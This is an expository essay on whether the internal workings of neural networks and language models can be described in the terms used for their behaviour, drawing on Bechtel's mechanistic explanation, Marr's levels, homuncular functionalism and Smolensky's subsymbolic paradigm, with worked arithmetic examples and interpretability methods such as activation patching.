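# Describing the inside of a neural network in the terms used for its behaviour

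## Neural networks, mechanisms and levels of description

An artificial neural network is a system of simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Psychologists and philosophers who use such systems as models of the mind call them connectionist networks. The language models behind today's chatbots are also neural networks. Given the text "6 + 8 =", a language model will normally continue with "14". People would naturally say that the model added six and eight, as they would of a schoolchild or a pocket calculator that gave the same answer.

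Those words may or may not also describe what happens inside the network. One component might take in six and eight and output their sum. The model might instead have memorized the answer. Or several components might each contribute something that is not a sum, and produce 14 only in combination. The printed answer is the same in every case. Even if one component does add, there is still the question of whether its parts also handle numbers, carry digits or apply rules.

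### Units, weights and training

Every unit has an activation, which is a number, and every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that is multiplied by the activation of the sending unit to give its influence on the next. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Connectionism*, a unit with activation 1 contributes 0.02 through a connection of weight 0.02. The receiving unit sums its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is a step function with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.65, a sum of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a sum of 0.2 gives 0. Many modern networks use a function that turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

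In a trivial sense, every unit of every network adds, even when the network is naming the capital of France. People mean more than this when they say that a model added six and eight. A network small enough to work through by hand shows what else is required.

Suppose a network must add two one-digit binary numbers, each represented by an input unit with activation 0 or 1. The ones digit of the answer should be 1 only when exactly one input is 1, since 1 + 1 in binary is 10. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that no choice of weights lets a network compute it if its connections run straight from input units to output units. Two hidden units between the inputs and the output, A and B, are enough to compute it. Each receives both inputs with weight 1, and A has a threshold of 0.5 and B a threshold of 1.5. The output unit receives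 A with weight 1 and B with weight −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Sum reaching A and B | A | B | Sum reaching the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 (either order) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Read B as the twos digit and the output as the ones digit, and the network adds correctly every time.

Larger networks have their units in layers, and setting the weights by hand soon becomes impractical. Connecting each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units takes 10,000 connections. Training sets the weights automatically. They start at random values, and for each example a learning rule changes each weight slightly to shrink the gap between the actual output and the desired one. In a network without hidden units, the change is a small learning rate, times the desired minus the actual activation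 of the output unit, times the activation of the sending unit. If the rate is 0.1, the desired value 1, the actual value 0.4 and the sender's activation 1, the weight rises by 0.06. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought into wide use in 1986, extends the method to hidden units by calculating how much each one contributed to the total error.

This procedure specifies the network's outputs but not what each hidden unit should do, so the hidden units end up with whatever weights produce those outputs. The results can be hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a 1987 network that turned written English into speech sounds. After training, vowels and consonants each had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units, rather than a unit of their own.

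### Transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each word or piece of a word (a token) has its own running list of numbers. Researchers call this list, or vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare to a context-free definition of the token, together with information about the token's position. Each block of the network then adds to the vector twice. In slightly simplified form, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as:

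h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Here h is the running vector before the block and h″ is the vector after it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and later layers take their input from it. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

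Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one by comparing numbers derived from the current vector with numbers derived from the vector at each position being scored. It turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1, mixes information from the positions in those proportions, and adds the result to the current vector. The vector for "bank" can therefore reflect "mud" and "fish" from earlier in the sentence.

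The feed-forward layer is a network with one hidden layer, of the kind described above, and it processes each position separately. Such layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

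Given "6 + 8 =", the model predicts the next token from the vector at the equals sign. That vector starts out with no information about either number, so any information it later contains about the 6 and the 8 must have arrived through attention. This follows from the design alone, but the design doesn't determine what information arrives or what the layers then do with it.

### Mechanisms, parts and operations

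Anyone with the weights can recompute every activation in a model exactly, but this doesn't explain how the model gets 14 in the way that a biologist explains how a heart pumps blood. Biologists do that by describing a mechanism. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart's chambers contract and relax, and its valves stop blood from flowing back. The blood is also a part, but a passive one that the operations move. Organisation includes both layout and timing, so the same chambers would not pump if they contracted in the wrong order.

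In the small adder, the parts are the units. Unit A's operation is to become active when at least one input is on, and unit B's is to become active when both are. The organisation is the wiring, through which A excites the output unit and B cancels that excitation.

Identifying a mechanism's parts requires different evidence from identifying its operations. Bechtel (2005) notes in *Mental Mechanisms* that researchers often establish one without the other, and that in psychology they have usually had to guess at operations without being able to take the brain apart in relevant ways. With a neural network the difficulty is nearly the reverse, because researchers can inspect every unit and weight from the start but do not know the operations. Even the working parts are uncertain, since Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that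 individual units, weights and attention heads often have no clear functional role.

Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to fill this gap. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, adopt Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism for the field. Barez and colleagues use a looser one, in which a mechanism is the organisation of activations, of representational units or of the transformations applied to them that together produce a behaviour. Because any one of these three is enough, a diagram of which components influence which others could satisfy the looser definition without showing what any of the components does. Under Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, such a diagram is an incomplete explanation.

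The parts of a mechanism can themselves be mechanisms. The heart is part of the circulatory system, and its muscle has parts that explain how it contracts. A level, in this sense, is a set of parts that work together to make up a larger whole. Bechtel stresses that these levels are local to a given mechanism, and that only the operations one level down directly explain how the whole produces its behaviour. Levels further down explain how the parts work. He also argues, from the history of fermentation research, that finding the right level can take decades.

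### Marr's levels of analysis

A different use of the word "level" is just as common in writing about neural networks. Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, explained it with a supermarket cash register. His first level, the computational theory, is an account of what the register computes and why. The register adds because shoppers expect a bill to meet four conditions that together define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price.

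His second level is representation and algorithm. The register might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column exceeds 9. It might instead use binary digits, and each system of numerals usually allows several procedures that give the same sums. The third level is the physical device, and a child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as a machine made of transistors.

Bechtel's levels relate a whole to its parts, whereas Marr's are three kinds of question about a single thing. A researcher can ask all three of Marr's questions about an entire language model, and again about one attention head inside it. Mixing up the questions causes confusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews rival accounts of how small networks do clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial, and traces much of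 the confusion to comparisons that ignored the level of abstraction.

Marr's first question, which function a system computes, has no obvious answer for a language model. The main training objective is to predict the next token, and it doesn't mention arithmetic. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts from this objective and reports a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. "It counts" would therefore be a poor description of the function that model computed. Newer models make far fewer such errors, but "it adds" is still a hypothesis about which function a network computes, and a few correct sums do not establish it.

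### Representation, vehicle and content

A representation is an internal state that stands for something. Williams and colleagues distinguish two aspects of a representation that people often conflate when they talk about "features" in neural networks. The vehicle is the state itself, such as the activation of a unit or a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The content is what the state stands for, such as the number eight or the Golden Gate Bridge. Vehicles have causes and effects inside the network, and their contents make sense of those causes and effects.

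In the small adder, B's activation is a vehicle whose content can be read in two ways. Someone using the network for logic would say that B represents "both inputs are true", and someone using it for arithmetic would say that it represents the twos digit. The activations are the same under either reading. Philosophers have long disputed what fixes the content of a representation, with theories that appeal to the state's causes, its effects, its history or its structural likeness to what it represents.

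Machine-learning researchers sometimes call any pattern of internal activations a representation, which makes the claim that networks have representations true by definition. A stricter sense of the term requires more than correlation. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a direction found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, that was strongly active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. They accept the sceptic's point that a network trained to predict text will inevitably contain states that correlate with things in the world. To count as a representation of the bridge, the direction must also play a causal role in how the model deals with the bridge, and that role must help explain the model's success.

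### Intervention

Researchers test whether an internal state has a causal role by changing it and observing what follows. In the Claude experiment, they set the bridge direction to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

A more exact method, called patching, copies an activation from one run into another. In the small adder with inputs 1 and 1, replacing B's activation with the one from a run with inputs 1 and 0 raises the sum reaching the output unit from 0 to 1. The output also changes from 0 to 1, as it should if B signals that both inputs are on.

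The same test works when nobody knows the answer in advance. Suppose someone suspects that a certain state in a language model carries the second number of an addition problem. They run the model on "5 + 3 =", save the state, and insert it while the model processes "6 + 8 =". The output should become 9 if the state carries the second number, or 8 if it carries the finished answer. If the output stays at 14, that suggests the state plays no part, though other components may have made up for the change. Barez and colleagues also warn that an analysis can find one real causal pathway and miss the rest. The prediction needs to be specific because damaging almost any part of a network will change the output somehow.

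A clean result of 9 supports a claim about what the state carries. It is much weaker evidence about what later layers do with that information, because the result would be 9 whether they carried out a procedure for adding or retrieved a stored answer for the pair 6 and 3.

### Two questions about the inside of a network

On a symbolic account of thinking, a mind contains structured representations, much like sentences, and thinking consists of applying rules to them according to their form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that takes any statement of the form "p and q" and produces "p", whatever the statement is about. On this account, a network given "6 + 8" would build a structure from separate states for the 6, the plus sign and the 8, then apply steps to that structure that would work equally well for other numbers.

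This raises the questions of whether a trained network's internal states are representations of the kind that symbolic accounts posit, and whether its internal processes are operations on those representations. The answers can differ. A network might have distinct, reusable states for 6 and 8 but still reach 14 by a process that doesn't resemble any rule of arithmetic. It might also have states that represent something but have no structure for a rule to work on, as B does in the small adder.

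Connectionists disagree about symbol processing. Those whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls radical regard it as a bad guess about how minds work. Others expect that a network, described more abstractly, will turn out to be a symbol processor implemented by its units. Because this second position is coherent, the fact that single units compute weighted sums is not by itself evidence against a symbolic account, just as the presence of transistors in a cash register is not evidence against saying that it carries digits.

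## The argument that parts rarely do what the whole does

A network whose units only compute weighted sums might still process symbols at some higher level of organisation. William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, has given a general reason to doubt that minds work this way. He made the case in a 1994 article on levels in cognitive science and again in papers of 2005 and 2008. He was writing about theories of the human mind, but the argument rests on how mechanisms work in general, so it ought to bear on trained networks too. In outline:

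1. To explain how a mechanism produces a phenomenon, researchers have to identify the operations of its parts, one level down.
2. In the mechanisms that scientists understand, the parts typically do things of a different kind from what the whole does.
3. Symbolic accounts of thinking give the mind's parts the same kind of activity as whole people, who read, write and transform symbols.
4. Symbolic accounts are therefore probably wrong about what the mind's parts do.

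The argument depends mostly on the generalisation about known mechanisms. Bechtel supports it by pointing out that parts organised in the right way can together do something that none of them can do alone, which he thinks is why mechanistic explanations are so powerful. An engineer can win a patent just for arranging existing components in a new way. In the small binary adder, neither hidden unit produces the sum by itself. Bechtel writes that it would be "a very unusual case in the history of science" if the operations inside a mind turned out to resemble the activities of a whole person.

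### How biochemistry got its operations

Bechtel's main example is fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. By the end of the eighteenth century chemists had identified carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen as the main elements in living things, and they began to describe bodily processes as changes in elemental composition. In 1789 Antoine Lavoisier proposed that part of the carbon in sugar gains oxygen and becomes carbon dioxide, while the remainder loses oxygen and becomes alcohol. In modern notation the overall change is:

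C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

The carbon dioxide on the right has a third of the carbon and two-thirds of the oxygen, so Lavoisier was right about the direction of the change. But many sequences of steps could lead from left to right, and the equation gives no reason to prefer any of them. Bechtel (2008), in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Psychology*, calls this approach under-constrained, because chemists had no principles for telling which operations on atoms were possible.

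Justus Liebig's theory of animal chemistry, published in 1842, shows how wrong a theory can be even when its formulas look respectable. Liebig proposed that animals build plant proteins directly into their tissues, burn carbohydrates and fats for heat, and break down protein when they do work. He wrote out detailed reactions for all of this. Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus tested the theory by climbing the Faulhorn in the Swiss Alps and measuring what they ate, what they excreted and how much work they did. Their results, published in 1866, did not fit the claim that all the energy for this work came from protein. Claude Bernard had already found that the liver makes glycogen, a storage carbohydrate, which contradicted Liebig's view that the reactions in animals only break substances down.

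Experiments from the 1830s onwards suggested that fermentation required living yeast, which made many people doubt that chemistry could explain it. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that a yeast extract containing no whole cells could still ferment sugar. He concluded that a single enzyme, which he named zymase, turned glucose into alcohol in a single reaction. Herschbach and Bechtel (2014) point out in *Mental Mechanisms and Psychological Construction* that this attributed fermentation to a part of the cell instead of the whole cell, without explaining how it happens. Buchner was wrong, but his proposal was useful because other researchers could test it.

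Chemists had meanwhile treated glucose with alkalis and obtained three simpler compounds: methylglyoxal, glyceraldehyde and dihydroxyacetone. After Buchner's discovery, researchers wondered whether any of these was an intermediate stage between sugar and alcohol. They asked, for example, whether methylglyoxal would ferment as rapidly as sugar. They had given up on describing the steps in terms of elements and had no other vocabulary, so they described each possible step as a fermentation in its own right. In Bechtel's terms, they were now looking too high. They gained little by it, because fermentation was the process the steps were supposed to explain.

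The solution came from organic chemists, who were working out the structure of compounds for their own reasons. They found that organic molecules consist of groups of atoms, such as amino, carboxyl, hydroxyl and phosphate groups, on a backbone of carbon. A reaction could add, remove or move a whole group. For example, phosphorylation adds a phosphate group, and decarboxylation removes a carboxyl group as carbon dioxide. Biochemists could then try to combine these operations into pathways and look for the enzyme responsible for each step.

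In the fermentation pathway that biochemists eventually established, enzymes phosphorylate glucose, split the result into two three-carbon compounds, and later remove carbon dioxide from each. None of these steps is itself a fermentation. Two of the intermediates are glyceraldehyde and dihydroxyacetone with a phosphate group added, so the early candidates were close. But nobody could have learned to look for phosphate by measuring how fast a compound fermented.

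Bechtel's history shows that capable scientists can have the right substances in front of them and still lack the concepts to describe what happens to them. He thinks there is no procedure for finding such concepts. Until someone has the necessary insight, cognitive scientists may have to work with operations from levels that are probably too high or too low. Bechtel does not survey mechanisms, though, and one history cannot establish how often parts differ in kind from wholes.

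### The people behind the symbolic models

Bechtel believes that symbolic accounts of the mind repeat the error of asking whether methylglyoxal ferments. His evidence is where their operations came from.

In 1936, when Alan Turing described the abstract device now known as a Turing machine, a computer was a person who did long calculations for a living, applying rules to the numbers on a page and writing down new ones. Turing's machine has a component with a finite number of states, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The component corresponds to the person and the tape to the paper. Later theorists who took the Turing machine as their model of the mind placed the counterparts of both the person and the paper inside the head.

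Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, shows the same closeness to human activity. According to Bechtel, Simon and his children carried out the program's operations themselves. Newell and Simon later developed a method in which people talked aloud while solving puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They built computer models from the steps that people reported. Although they tested these models against data on human performance, the operations they tested were still ones that people had reported performing.

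Noam Chomsky's 1957 grammar used transformations, such as the one that relates a passive sentence to an active one, as part of a compact description of language. Psychologists then suggested that speakers and listeners carry out these transformations mentally, and predicted that a sentence with more transformations would take longer to process. Early experiments supported the prediction, but later ones often did not.

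In a well-known 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a short list of digits and then judged whether a test digit had been on it. Each extra digit on the list added a roughly constant amount to their response time. Sternberg compared several models of how people search their memory and argued that the best-fitting one described their actual mental operations. All of the models assumed that people mentally scan symbols stored in memory. The experiment could therefore provide evidence for one kind of scanning over another, but it gave no independent evidence that people scan at all.

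None of this proves that symbolic accounts are false, since a theory with a suspicious origin can still be right. Bechtel accepts that it is legitimate to model one mechanism by analogy with another. But the resemblance to a clerk at a desk is not a reason to believe the theory, because researchers built it in from the start. It would be a striking finding if they had discovered reading and writing operations in the brain independently.

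For most of its history, cognitive psychology could study mental processes only through behaviour, because its evidence consisted of errors and reaction times. Biochemists could block a reaction and watch an intermediate build up, or add a suspected intermediate and see whether the later reactions went ahead. Researchers who study trained networks are much more like the biochemists, because they can copy an activation from one run into another, which is equivalent to adding a suspected intermediate.

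### An argument from evolution

Bechtel's second argument against symbol-processing parts is evolutionary, and he presents it cautiously because people often misuse such arguments. He argues that distinctively human behaviour arose largely as evolution reorganised components that our close primate relatives also have. It would be peculiar if components for processing symbols had evolved in species that could not yet use symbols, and had then become the basis of our ability to use them.

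Bechtel takes a possible alternative from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In humans, the prefrontal cortex controls the vocal apparatus. In monkeys, the corresponding areas inhibit learned associations and help the animal form new ones. Deacon suggests that this inhibition might have been an early form of negation. If so, a component that originally did nothing symbolic acquired a role in language because of how it was connected to everything else. Bechtel treats this as a tentative hypothesis, and it seems hard to test directly.

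The argument also has a gap, because a species might have no public symbols and still use internal ones, for example to keep track of places or other animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn base their case for symbols on the systematic way in which thoughts combine, and they would say that many animals use internal symbols.

Even if the argument holds for brains, it does not carry over to language models. Their weights start at random values, so training has no ancestral components to reorganise. They also learn entirely from symbols, including a great deal of text in which people work through sums and proofs step by step. It would not be strange for training on such material to produce components that handle symbols, although this is no evidence that it does.

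### Units as too low a level

The pioneers of connectionist networks modelled their units loosely on neurons. This spared them the mistake of building a human agent's activities into the parts, but Bechtel thinks that they risked repeating the mistake of the chemists who tried to explain fermentation with elements. Atoms of carbon and oxygen do change partners during fermentation, and neurons are certainly involved in thinking. In each case the operations that do the explaining probably belong to larger parts. (Paul Smolensky, whose theory places the exact laws of cognition at the level of units, would disagree.)

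Vision is one of the few functions for which neuroscientists have identified such parts. They recorded from single neurons while varying what an animal saw, and found that neurons in a given brain area process similar information from different parts of the visual field. One area extracts edges, another shape and colour, another motion, and each passes its results to later areas. Within an area, neurons are connected in columns, and those in the same column deal with the same part of the visual field. So although the recordings came from individual neurons, the parts with identifiable operations were columns and areas.

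Bechtel admits that in many respects these operations are what anyone would have guessed from behaviour, because people do see colour, shape and motion. The surprises were in the details, since the shapes that neurons detect are often more complex than simple geometrical ones, and some of the motion they register is circular. This admission weakens his case a little, because in an area where researchers have made real progress, ordinary words for what a person sees were a fair first description of what the parts detect.

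The complaint about looking at too low a level means something different when we are explaining a trained network. As a theory of the mind, a connectionist network could be false, because real neurons may not behave like its units. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, list several differences. Neurons pass signals through direct structural links as well as synapses, release chemicals that affect whole circuits at once, and may carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time.

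A language model, by contrast, does consist of units and weights, so a description of its weighted sums is true. The only remaining objection is that this description is at the wrong level of detail to explain how the model completes "6 + 8 =".

A researcher with the weights can list every step between the prompt and the answer, whereas Lavoisier did not know the steps between sugar and alcohol. But the list has billions of entries and covers only one prompt. The researcher cannot tell from it which units belong together, or which steps would recur for "7 + 9 =". A biochemist who could track every atom in a yeast cell but had no concept of a phosphate group would be in much the same position.

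In a trained network, the two errors that Bechtel describes have different consequences. A description at too low a level is true but explains little, while one at too high a level, such as the claim that a certain group of units adds the two numbers, may be wrong about what the units do.

### Parts that do perform the whole task

Bechtel says only that it would be unusual for parts to do what the whole does, so one counterexample cannot refute him. Many counterexamples would be evidence against his claim, however, and the philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks they are common. In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, she mentions a machine that lifts boxes because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and a piano string that vibrates partly because its molecules do. She also cites the claim that planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate.

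These examples vary in quality. A planet's rotation comes from the motion of the material that formed it, and the spin of nuclei contributes essentially nothing. The camshaft does lift something, but a hydraulic machine could lift boxes equally well without one, so it seems to be a coincidence that "lift" describes both the part and the machine. Sober (1982) gives a better example in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, where an organism can digest its food partly because parasites in its gut digest it. Here the part does the same thing as the whole, and this helps the whole do it.

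Computing has even clearer examples. To add two eight-digit binary numbers, an engineer can chain together eight copies of a circuit that adds a single column. Each copy takes in two digits and the carry from the column to its right, and outputs one digit of the answer and a new carry. These circuits each add, but the logic gates inside them do not. A gate signals, for example, that both its inputs are on.

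Merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order, takes the repetition further. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same procedure, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, it splits the list into 5, 2 and 8, 1, then splits these into single numbers, which need no sorting. Merging pairs of single numbers gives 2, 5 and 1, 8. The last merge takes 1 over 2, then 2 over 8, then 5 over 8, and finally the remaining 8. A list of a million items takes about twenty rounds of splitting to reach single items, and at every stage before that, "sorting" accurately describes what happens to each half.

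A defender of Bechtel could reply that the stages of merge sort are steps in a procedure and may all run on the same hardware, so they aren't parts of a mechanism in the way a heart valve is. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to the chained adder, whose parts are separate pieces of circuitry.

How rare such parts are therefore depends on which mechanisms one counts. Parts that do the whole job seem to be rare in organs and cells. They are common in devices designed for computing, because breaking a problem into smaller versions of itself is a good way to solve it. A trained network is like a designed computer in that its job is to compute, but like an organ in that nobody laid out its parts. It isn't obvious which set of cases gives the better estimate, so Bechtel's generalisation probably deserves less weight for networks than for brains.

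The counterexamples don't remove his other worry, which is that an explanation in the same terms as the phenomenon explains little. Sober's paper distinguishes explaining why a particular event occurred from explaining what a capacity is. Parts with the same capacity as the whole can provide a good explanation of an event. For example, an animal may have digested its meal because its parasites did. But this doesn't explain what digestion is, because the parasites' own digestion still needs explaining. Similarly, finding a component that adds would help to explain why a model answered 14, but anyone who wanted to know how a network can add at all would have to look inside the component.

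### Ever simpler homunculi

Philosophers call this worry the problem of the homunculus, or little man in the head. If someone explains how a person sees by positing an inner man who looks at an inner picture, the inner man's seeing also needs an explanation. Positing a second man inside the first only postpones the problem. Yet several writers have defended homunculi, including the psychologist Fred Attneave and the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Daniel Dennett and William Lycan. They argue that an explanation can include an inner agent as long as it is less capable than the agent whose behaviour it helps to explain.

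Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, describes a little man who keeps a library in the head. To tie a person's shoes, he takes down a book of instructions and carries them out one by one. When an instruction calls for the left hand to grasp a lace, he rings a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose job is, Fodor writes, "in essence, a microcosm of supervising tying one's shoe". The foreman supervises workers who do things such as search for traces of shoelace or flex a finger. Fodor used the little man to stand in for psychological faculties that nobody could yet specify, and to make plain that an account of them was missing.

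Dennett gave the idea its best-known form in the 1970s, using artificial intelligence as his model. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the computer into subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. Each subsystem is a homunculus. The programmer then breaks these into smaller and less clever homunculi, and continues until they only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. At that point, Dennett wrote, they are functionaries who can be "replaced by a machine". Gessell and De Brigard note that Lycan named this strategy homuncular functionalism.

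This position has a lot in common with Bechtel's. According to Figdor, homuncular functionalists require the capacities of the parts to be different from and simpler than the capacity of the whole, and they require the decomposition to continue until nothing psychological is left. So they too expect psychological vocabulary to stop being useful at some level. Bechtel expects this to happen one level below the phenomenon, whereas Dennett expects it to happen gradually over many levels.

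The chained adder falls between these positions, since the word "adds" is accurate one level down but not at the level below that. Someone who learns that the device consists of eight one-column adders knows how the carries travel and can predict what will go wrong if the third adder breaks, even without knowing how a column is added. Using the same verb for the parts as for the whole is informative when the parts have a smaller job and the explanation includes how they are connected.

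Dennett later revised his view of where the decomposition ends. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he still considers the strategy basically right, but regrets having imagined neurons as obedient clerks. He now thinks that they compete with one another for energy and raw materials, and that he stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". By 2017 he placed the truly mindless machinery inside the neuron, among its proteins. Gessell and De Brigard see a difficulty in this, because if neurons themselves need to be described in terms of goals, a hierarchy that researchers build down from people's abilities may not match one that they build up from neurons.

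An artificial network avoids part of this difficulty. Its units have no needs and do not compete for anything, so the decomposition is certain to end in parts that require no intelligence. It is much less certain that the parts found by working down from the behaviour will match those found by working up from the units. A researcher who starts from "the model adds two numbers" might arrive at a component that reads the first number, another that reads the second and a third that combines them. Grouping the units that act together might produce no group that corresponds to any of the three.

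### Whether psychological words apply to parts at all

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject the question of how quickly the vocabulary should change. In a 2003 book, they argued that words such as "remembers", "decides" and "believes" make sense only when applied to a whole animal. In their view, saying that a brain or a neuron decides is nonsense, in roughly the way that saying a knee is married is nonsense. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), Bennett and Hacker insist that they were clarifying the concepts neuroscientists use, not proposing a rival theory. Bechtel thinks that an experiment could in principle vindicate the symbolic account, whereas on Bennett and Hacker's view no experiment could show that a neuron decides anything.

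Dennett replies that scientists who use such words for parts of the brain are attributing only what he calls "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the capacities that people have. Figdor thinks this concedes too much, because it assumes before looking at the evidence that the word must change its meaning when its subject changes. "Rotates" means the same thing for a ballerina as for a planet, although they rotate in different ways. Her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind* extends the point to psychological words, and in its chapter *The Nonsense View* she argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards.

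Figdor proposes using mathematical models to settle where psychological terms apply. In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The model captures how people make more mistakes when they hurry. Researchers have since applied it to fruit flies to find out whether a genetic flaw affects their decisions. Nobody could know beforehand that the model would fit the flies, and Figdor takes the fit as evidence that flies make decisions in the same sense as people do. If it also fitted some part of a brain, she would say that the part decides.

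García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, objects that Figdor's defence of this literal reading begs the question. The objection seems to have some merit. Figdor acknowledges that when scientists extend a model to a new domain, the words they use to interpret its equations don't necessarily keep their old meaning. A kettle and a cup of tea cool according to the same equation, but many quite different things also share an equation without anyone wanting to use one word for them all.

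The dispute matters more for some descriptions of a language model's insides than for others. Bennett and Hacker's argument concerns psychological words. Since a language model is not an animal, the argument seems to count against saying that the whole model remembers or believes, let alone one of its layers. But people say that a cash register "adds" without implying that it has a mind. The standard for adding is also unusually clear. A component adds if, over a wide range of cases, the number its output stands for is the sum of the numbers its inputs stand for. To apply this standard, we still need a way to establish what the inputs and outputs stand for, and Figdor warns that the numbers inside an artificial network are not enough to determine this.

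## Exact laws for units, approximate laws for concepts

Bechtel gives a reason to doubt that the parts of a mind read, infer or apply rules, but he offers no theory of what they do instead. Smolensky proposed one for connectionist networks in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). In his theory, which he calls the subsymbolic paradigm, the exact laws of thinking are numerical laws about the activations of units, and the units stand for things finer than the concepts people have words for. Descriptions in terms of concepts and rules are often useful and sometimes very accurate, but they are approximations. He presents the position as a series of numbered hypotheses and says he is trying to make it clear and coherent, not to prove it true.

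### The hypothesis of unconscious rules

People sometimes follow explicit rules, as when a beginner in physics recalls that voltage equals current times resistance and uses this to calculate an answer. Such written rules are valuable because anyone can consult them, different people reach the same conclusions from them, and they work even for someone with no experience. Smolensky accepts that symbolic models describe this conscious rule-following well.

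People do most skilled things without consciously following rules. Fluent speakers don't consult a grammar, and an experienced physicist may see the answer to a problem without going through the steps. Smolensky calls whatever produces such behaviour the intuitive processor. His hypothesis 4, which he states in order to reject it, is that the intuitive processor runs programs much like conscious rules. The programs have a similar syntax, because they consist of sentence-like rules that the processor follows one after another (4a), and a similar semantics, because their symbols refer to essentially the concepts that people consciously use (4b). If this were right, an expert would follow the same rules as a novice, but quickly and unconsciously.

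He gives only brief reasons for rejecting this. AI systems built on hypothesis 4 had been too brittle to match human experts, nobody had managed to write down common sense as rules, and the hypothesis had contributed almost nothing to understanding how brains represent knowledge. He calls the belief that networks will do better a hunch, and in 1988 he thought a serious test was at least a decade away.

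### Vectors, patterns and the limits of description

Hypothesis 8a replaces the rules with an equation. The state of the intuitive processor is a vector, with one number for the activation of each unit, and a differential equation determines how the vector changes over time. A typical equation of this kind is:

daᵢ/dt = −aᵢ + f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i, and f is a nonlinear function. Each unit's activation moves towards a target value determined by its weighted inputs. A computer simulates this in small time steps. If a unit's activation is 0.2, its target is 0.8 and the time step is 0.1, the new activation is 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.26. The weights are the system's knowledge, and in a network that learns, a second differential equation changes them.

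Under Smolensky's hypothesis 8b, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The simplest alternative would give each unit the meaning of a word, such as "coffee" or "cup". Smolensky thinks that such a network might explain how quickly people name words but could never answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A symbolic program can give its symbols simple meanings because it performs complicated operations on them. A network's operations are simple, so he concludes that the meanings have to be complicated.

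In a purely linear network, these patterns obey laws of their own, because the effect of two patterns together is the sum of their separate effects. With nonlinear units, the effects no longer simply add. Suppose a unit outputs the sum of its inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative, and one pattern sends it −1 while another sends it 3. Separately, the patterns produce activations of 0 and 3, which add up to 3, but together they produce 2. To work out how patterns interact, an analyst usually has to return to the individual units or accept an approximation.

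Hypothesis 8c generalises this to the claim that complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are "generally tractable" only below the level of concepts. A description in terms of concepts must cover only some aspects of the processing, be qualitative, or hold only under an idealisation.

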